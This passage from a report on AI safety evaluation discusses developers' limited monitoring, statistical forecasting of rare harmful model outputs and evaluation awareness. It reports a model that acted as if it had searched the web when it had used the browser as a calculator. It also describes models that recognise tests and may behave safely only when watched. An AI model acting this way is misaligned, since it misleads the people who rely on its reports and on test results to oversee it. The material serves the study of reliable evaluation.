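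Developers have responded to some of the criticism by making more limited claims. Anthropic presented its first report as an account of the existing level of risk rather than as a full safety case. Bowman also defends learning by doing, because work on a real deployment exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. He found the usual division into arguments about capability, alignment and control inadequate for current models. Anthropic resolved some of METR's objections by giving it further information in private, which other readers did not have.

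Anthropic's February 2026 report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and in August the company changed that report's rating to "low" as well. It acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced models as agents, so its earlier monitoring records must have covered less.

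### Forecasting rare failures from many samples

Some researchers have tried to estimate rare failures directly. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can get a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. Angell and colleagues tested 313 harmful requests on five small, openly available models trained to refuse such requests. Among them, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

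Sampling every request 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so they used importance sampling. They altered each model to make harmful answers common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to give each of those answers. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would probably have contained no failures.

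This works well for harms that the altered model produces readily. If the original model has a kind of failure that the altered one almost never shows, the estimate will usually be too low.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) addressed a different problem: a large deployment will include riskier requests than a small test. They estimated the probability p of a harmful answer to each test request, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest. Their model implies that −ln p for the riskiest request shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a p of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The factor is then two-thirds, so the riskiest of 10,000 should have a p of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60.

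Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Under the zero-failure rule, 900 answers without a failure would still allow 300 failures in 90,000. The gain comes from measuring a probability for each request instead of only a pass or a fail. It depends on the trend continuing and on test and real requests coming from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt.

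To forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, Williams and colleagues kept the opening of past ChatGPT conversations, had the model write the next reply and counted the misbehaviour. They then compared the forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, while the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. In these cases, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search.

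The method predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. But across all 20 kinds, it did no better overall than assuming the new model would behave like the old one.

This is the closest anyone has come to supplying an operational profile for a general-purpose model. Published forecasts could also provide the count that θ requires, if developers recorded how often the actual rate stayed below the forecast. But that record would concern fairly common misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

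### When a model can tell a test from real use

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that can tell the two apart may behave well only when it detects a test, which would make good test results weak evidence about real use. This is the earlier problem of a test that cannot fail. Suppose the invoice company had θ = 0.9 but also thought there was a 5% chance that the model would pass every test however badly it performed in use. The company's worst-case confidence would never exceed 93%, however many test invoices it checked.

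Current models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as questions written like an exam. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a related signal inside six openly available models. A simple classifier reading their internal activity separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

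A model that can recognise a test may behave differently because of it, and developers cannot rule this out by checking whether the model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions this in evaluations and in real use, but warns that a model may be aware of a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely in tests, even when they never mention being tested.

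Tests drawn from real work reduce the problem. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 flagged simulated conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real conversations. The invoice company can also check the model's answers on live invoices before paying them, so that the test and the real work are the same.

That is not possible for the most serious risks. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, notes that many of these risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details.
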